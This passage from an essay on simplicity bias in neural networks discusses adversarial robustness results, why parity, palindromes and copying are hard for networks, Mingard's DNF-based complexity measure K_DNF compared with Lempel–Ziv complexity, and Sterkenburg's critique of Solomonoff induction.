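| Ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets (%) | 90.74 | 91.04 | 91.79 | 92.05 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred ones (%) | 79.70 | 79.45 | 81.25 | 78.63 |
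| Accuracy under a gradient-based attack (%) | 41.21 | 40.68 | 28.07 | 26.59 |

A stronger preference for simplicity slightly improved accuracy on new photographs of the same kinds of object. On corrupted images, it helped only up to a point. It did the most harm when an attacker used the network's gradients to find small changes that would make it misclassify an image. The transformer version showed the same pattern, and weakening its preference raised its accuracy under this attack from 21.7 to 32.5 per cent. Complexity may not fully explain the harm, since smoother neurons might also give the attacker more useful gradients.

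The best setting also depended on the model. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the convolutional models did best with a slightly stronger preference than they started with, while the transformer, which started with the strongest preference, did best with a weaker one. Many of the differences in the study are below two percentage points and have no reported error ranges.

A preference for simplicity does harm when the simple feature stops predicting the right answer. The newer CIFAR-10 test sets did not include such a change, since they contain ordinary photographs in which coarse shapes are still informative. The results on those test sets therefore need not conflict with the findings of Shah and colleagues, who blame a preference for simple features for failures on unfamiliar data.

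### A bias that has to suit the task

Shortcuts are consistent with the Bayesian account of generalisation, because its error bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. By that standard, the networks that used the digit and ignored the vehicle generalised perfectly. A low generalisation error therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule.

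The tables of data, the algorithmic tasks and the noisy linear feature are a more serious problem, because there the preference for simplicity increased errors on ordinary test data. This preference can explain good generalisation only where the target is simple in the sense that the network favours. Image classification meets this condition, and Teney and colleagues argue that it does so because researchers settled on ReLU and similar functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, these networks succeed partly because people chose a bias that suited the benchmarks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a similar theoretical point from 2022, that being able to fit noise harmlessly on one problem can prevent a learner from doing so on another.

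Modular addition makes it harder to state when a preference for simplicity worsens predictions. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low because one line of code computes it, yet ReLU networks learn it late or not at all.

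## Is Kolmogorov complexity the simplicity that networks prefer?

Like modular addition, parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), recognising palindromes, and copying a whole string of digits from input to output all have very short programs but are difficult for standard networks. These examples are consistent with the simplicity-bias bound, which allows simple outputs to be rare, but they rule out the stronger claim that networks favour every function with low Kolmogorov complexity.

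### Short programs, small volumes

A program can be short because it repeats one instruction many times. For example, a program can compute parity by reading the digits in turn and flipping a stored bit at each 1. A standard fully connected network has no loop, so its weights have to encode every repetition separately.

Seven ReLU neurons are enough to compute the parity of seven digits. Each neuron sums the digits and subtracts a different whole number from 0 to 6, and the output neuron combines the results using suitable weights of alternating sign. But each of the seven neurons must weight the digits almost equally, which rarely happens when the weights are random.

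A short program can copy a string of any length, but a network needs suitable weights for each output. In a network without hidden layers, each output has its own weights, so the probabilities of copying each digit multiply. If each output copied its digit with probability 1 per cent, all 32 outputs of a 32-digit network would do so with probability 10^(−64). Copying a single digit is a different function, and perceptrons are biased towards it. Because the outputs have separate weights, a network that has learned to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. The last binary digit of an odd number is always 1, so a last output that is always 1 fits the training data, and learning to copy the other digits does not change that output's weights.

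To recognise a palindrome, a network must compare the first digit with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, with separate weights for each pair. Palindromes are also rare. Only one 20-digit binary string in 1,024 is a palindrome, so a set of 500 random examples contains none about 60 per cent of the time, and a function that always answers "no" then fits every example.

### A network that is also a formula

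In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) built a network whose weights encode a logical formula, which gives a complexity measure derived from the network itself. The details below are from Mingard's thesis, which includes the study as a chapter.

The formulas are in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning each is an OR of clauses. Each clause is an AND of literals, and a literal is an input digit or its negation. The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron represents one clause. A weight of 1 means the digit must be 1, a weight of −1 means it must be 0, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't matter. The neuron adds up the weighted digits and a constant, which is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1. The sum is 1 when the input satisfies the clause, and it falls by 1 for each false literal. ReLU turns negative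 sums into 0, so the neuron outputs 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise. The output neuron returns 1 if any clause is true, and a final sign can negate the whole formula.

Take the function "copy the second digit if the first is 1, otherwise copy the third". It outputs 1 for the inputs 001, 011, 110 and 111. A formula with one clause for each of these inputs has 12 literals. But 001 and 011 differ only in the second digit, so a single clause that ignores this digit covers both, and the other two inputs merge in the same way. The result is (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3), with four literals. No shorter formula works, because x1 has to appear both with and without negation. The network needs two hidden neurons:

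| Clause | Weights on x1, x2, x3 | Constant | Sum for input 011 | Sum for input 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT x1 AND x3 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 for 011 and 0 for 101, as it should be.

Mingard and colleagues prove that weight settings and formulas correspond one to one, apart from the order of the clauses. Many formulas can express the same function, so they define a function's complexity, K_DNF, as the number of literals in its shortest formula. K_DNF is also the smallest number of non-zero weights the hidden layer needs to compute the function. Since every non-zero weight is 1 or −1, that number equals the squared norm of these weights, a standard measure of their overall size.

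Parity has the highest K_DNF of all functions. Changing any digit changes the answer, so each input with the answer 1 needs its own clause. For seven digits, the shortest formula has 64 clauses of seven literals each, or 448 literals in total.

### What random weights compute

To measure the prior, Mingard drew each hidden weight at random from −1, 0 and 1. With four input digits and eight hidden neurons, 100 million draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. The constant functions were the most common, and the logarithm of a function's probability fell roughly linearly as K_DNF rose.

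Parity was among the missing functions. The eight neurons have 32 weights, which allow 3^32 settings, about 1.9 × 10^15. To compute parity, the neurons must hold eight particular clauses, in any of 8! = 40,320 orders. The probability of parity is therefore about 2 × 10^(−11), roughly 700,000 times lower than the average for all functions.

However, a short formula doesn't guarantee a high probability. With seven digits and 64 hidden neurons, the function that copies the first digit has a formula with only one literal, but virtually every neuron must include that literal, because a clause without it would give the wrong answer for some input. The probability is about (1/3)^64, or 3 × 10^(−31). Adding neurons makes the function even less likely, and in an infinitely wide network of this kind only constant functions remain. In ordinary networks, width has much less effect on the prior.

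### Weight decay as a penalty on long formulas

Because the weights are discrete, Mingard trained the network by proposing random changes to single weights and nearly always rejecting those that increased the training error. Weight decay, which normally penalises large weights, here penalises non-zero ones with strength λ. In Mingard's approximation, this penalty multiplies the probability of each function that fits the data by e^(−λK_DNF), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

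The networks took seven binary digits as input and were trained on between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible examples. Without weight decay, they eventually learned the parity of up to four chosen digits, but did no better than chance on the parity of six or seven. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 greatly improved results for up to four digits but did not help for more. On the parity of four digits, a network that reached perfect accuracy had learned exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula.

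The approximation seems to understate this effect. With λ = 0.01, the factor for a function of 32 literals, such as the parity of four digits, is 0.73, a small change compared with probabilities that vary over many orders of magnitude. The formula assumes that the networks with the fewest non-zero weights contribute most of each function's total, which may not be true of the networks that training finds.

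More data made the predictions worse on the parity of all seven digits. To see why, suppose a learner knows 127 of the 128 answers and chooses the shortest formula that fits them. If the missing answer is 1, leaving out its clause saves seven literals. If it is 0, treating it as 1 lets seven neighbouring clauses drop one literal each. Either way, the shortest formula has 441 literals instead of the 448 needed for parity, and it gets the last answer wrong. A learner that preferred short programs would get it right, since parity with one exception takes longer to describe than parity.

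Mingard also trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with SGD on the same functions. The results were similar, except that these networks learned large parities more easily. The order in which networks learn may partly explain why large parities were still difficult. If the digits are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the parity of k digits is, up to sign, their product, which is a term of degree k. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn low-degree terms first, though it leaves open when this happens.

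### Formula length and Lempel–Ziv complexity compared

K_DNF and Lempel–Ziv complexity agree on the simplest functions but differ greatly on others. The table applies both to functions of seven digits.

| Function | K_DNF (literals) | C_LZ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copy the first digit | 1 | 21 |
| Sixth digit is 0 and seventh is 1 | 2 | 28 |
| Input is a palindrome | 12 | 56 |
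| Parity of the last four digits | 32 | 56 |
| Parity of all seven digits | 448 | 91 |

According to Mingard, a typical random function scores close to 128 on both Lempel–Ziv complexity and K_DNF. Full parity is therefore simpler than a random function by the Lempel–Ziv measure but far more complex by K_DNF. The K_DNF ranking better fits the discrete network's failure on parity.

The two measures also differ on repeating patterns. The third function in the table outputs 0100 repeated 32 times. Repeating 01001 instead gives a C_LZ of 31.5, which is almost as low. But five does not divide a power of two, so the pattern never lines up with the input digits, and the formula has to involve all seven.

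For three and four input digits, the discrete network's prior followed K_DNF much more closely than it followed Lempel–Ziv complexity. With more digits, the sample was too small for a proper comparison. The closer fit is less surprising because K_DNF counts the network's own weights, whereas Lempel and Ziv devised their measure for strings in general.

K_DNF doesn't explain every counterexample. A palindrome test needs only 12 literals, because the formula can list the ways a pair of digits might differ and then negate the result. Copying a string needs one literal per output. The balance between 0s and 1s, which Mingard and colleagues studied in 2019, doesn't explain parity, since a function that copies one digit is equally balanced.

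### Does every predictor favour simplicity?

If different measures suit different networks, it is unclear what Kolmogorov complexity adds. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that it adds no objective standard. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weights every program on a universal computer by 2^(−l), where l is the program's length in bits. Some researchers treat it as a gold standard that neural networks approximate.

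Sterkenburg's argument starts from the link between probabilities and code lengths that the coding theorem also uses. Every computable predictor defines a code with short codewords for the strings to which it assigns high probability, so every such predictor is biased towards strings that are simple under its own code. For example, if a predictor gave one patternless string a probability of one half, its code would describe that string in a single bit. For any computable predictor, one can also choose a universal computer and limits on its running time that make the predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction.

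Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the ideal method works. Its predictions converge to the correct probabilities for any source that a computer could simulate. The proof requires only that the method give every such source some weight, however small, and simpler sources need not get more. No computable predictor can match this. For any such predictor, a program can always choose a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and so generate a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

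He applies this criticism to the Occam's razor study by Mingard and colleagues, which suggests a link between simplicity-biased networks and Solomonoff induction. He grants that the match between a network's prior and a popular compression method is interesting, but says it "can only be a starting point". Researchers still have to ask which data the bias suits.

One reply is that researchers tested for simplicity bias by applying the same 1976 measure to RNA, price models and neural networks, adjusting only the constants a and b, rather than by using each system's own code. This test can fail, as it did for the random matrix map. With this measure, tanh networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 also had different slopes, and the difference predicted how well they learned. If each network's own code were used instead, both slopes would be exactly 1 and that difference would disappear.

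This answers the charge that "networks favour simplicity" is empty, but not the rest of the objection. The success of Lempel–Ziv complexity shows that many systems often produce repetitive outputs, but not that they do so because they approximate a universal standard. A network can be biased against parity, for example, even though a short program computes it. The success of Lempel–Ziv complexity also gives no reason to expect the functions people want to learn to be simple in this sense.

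The evidence and the counterexamples are both consistent with the view that a network's prior correlates with Kolmogorov complexity on typical problems but isn't equal to it. The relation is stronger in one direction, because a function with a short formula or a repetitive output string also has a short program, but a function with a short program may have neither.

A network's design determines which short programs it can use. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so one small filter can copy a string of any length. A recurrent network, which feeds its state back as an input, can compute parity by applying one rule to each digit in turn.

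### Good networks and better ones

Mingard uses the term "first-order generalisation" for the part of a network's success that comes from the prior. The prior explains why networks that could fit random labels do not usually overfit badly on real data, but not why one good network beats another. On CIFAR-10, for example, a fully connected network does better than chance, but a convolutional network does much better. Both favour simple functions, so the strength of that preference alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap also depends on which functions each design makes simple, and a convolutional network makes it easy to detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image.

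Suppose the PAC-Bayes bound is exact and there are two classes and 10,000 training examples. An error of 50 per cent, which is guessing, corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−10,000) for the training labels, an error of 10 per cent to about 2^(−1,520), and an error of 5 per cent to about 2^(−740). The gap between guessing and 10 per cent error is therefore about 8,480 bits, while the gap between 10 and 5 per cent is only about 780. A rough estimate of complexity can explain why a network does better than guessing and still be too crude to predict whether its error is 10 or 5 per cent.

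Training choices also matter at this finer scale. According to Mingard, changing the learning rate or batch size often changes the error on new data, even though the architecture and its prior stay the same.
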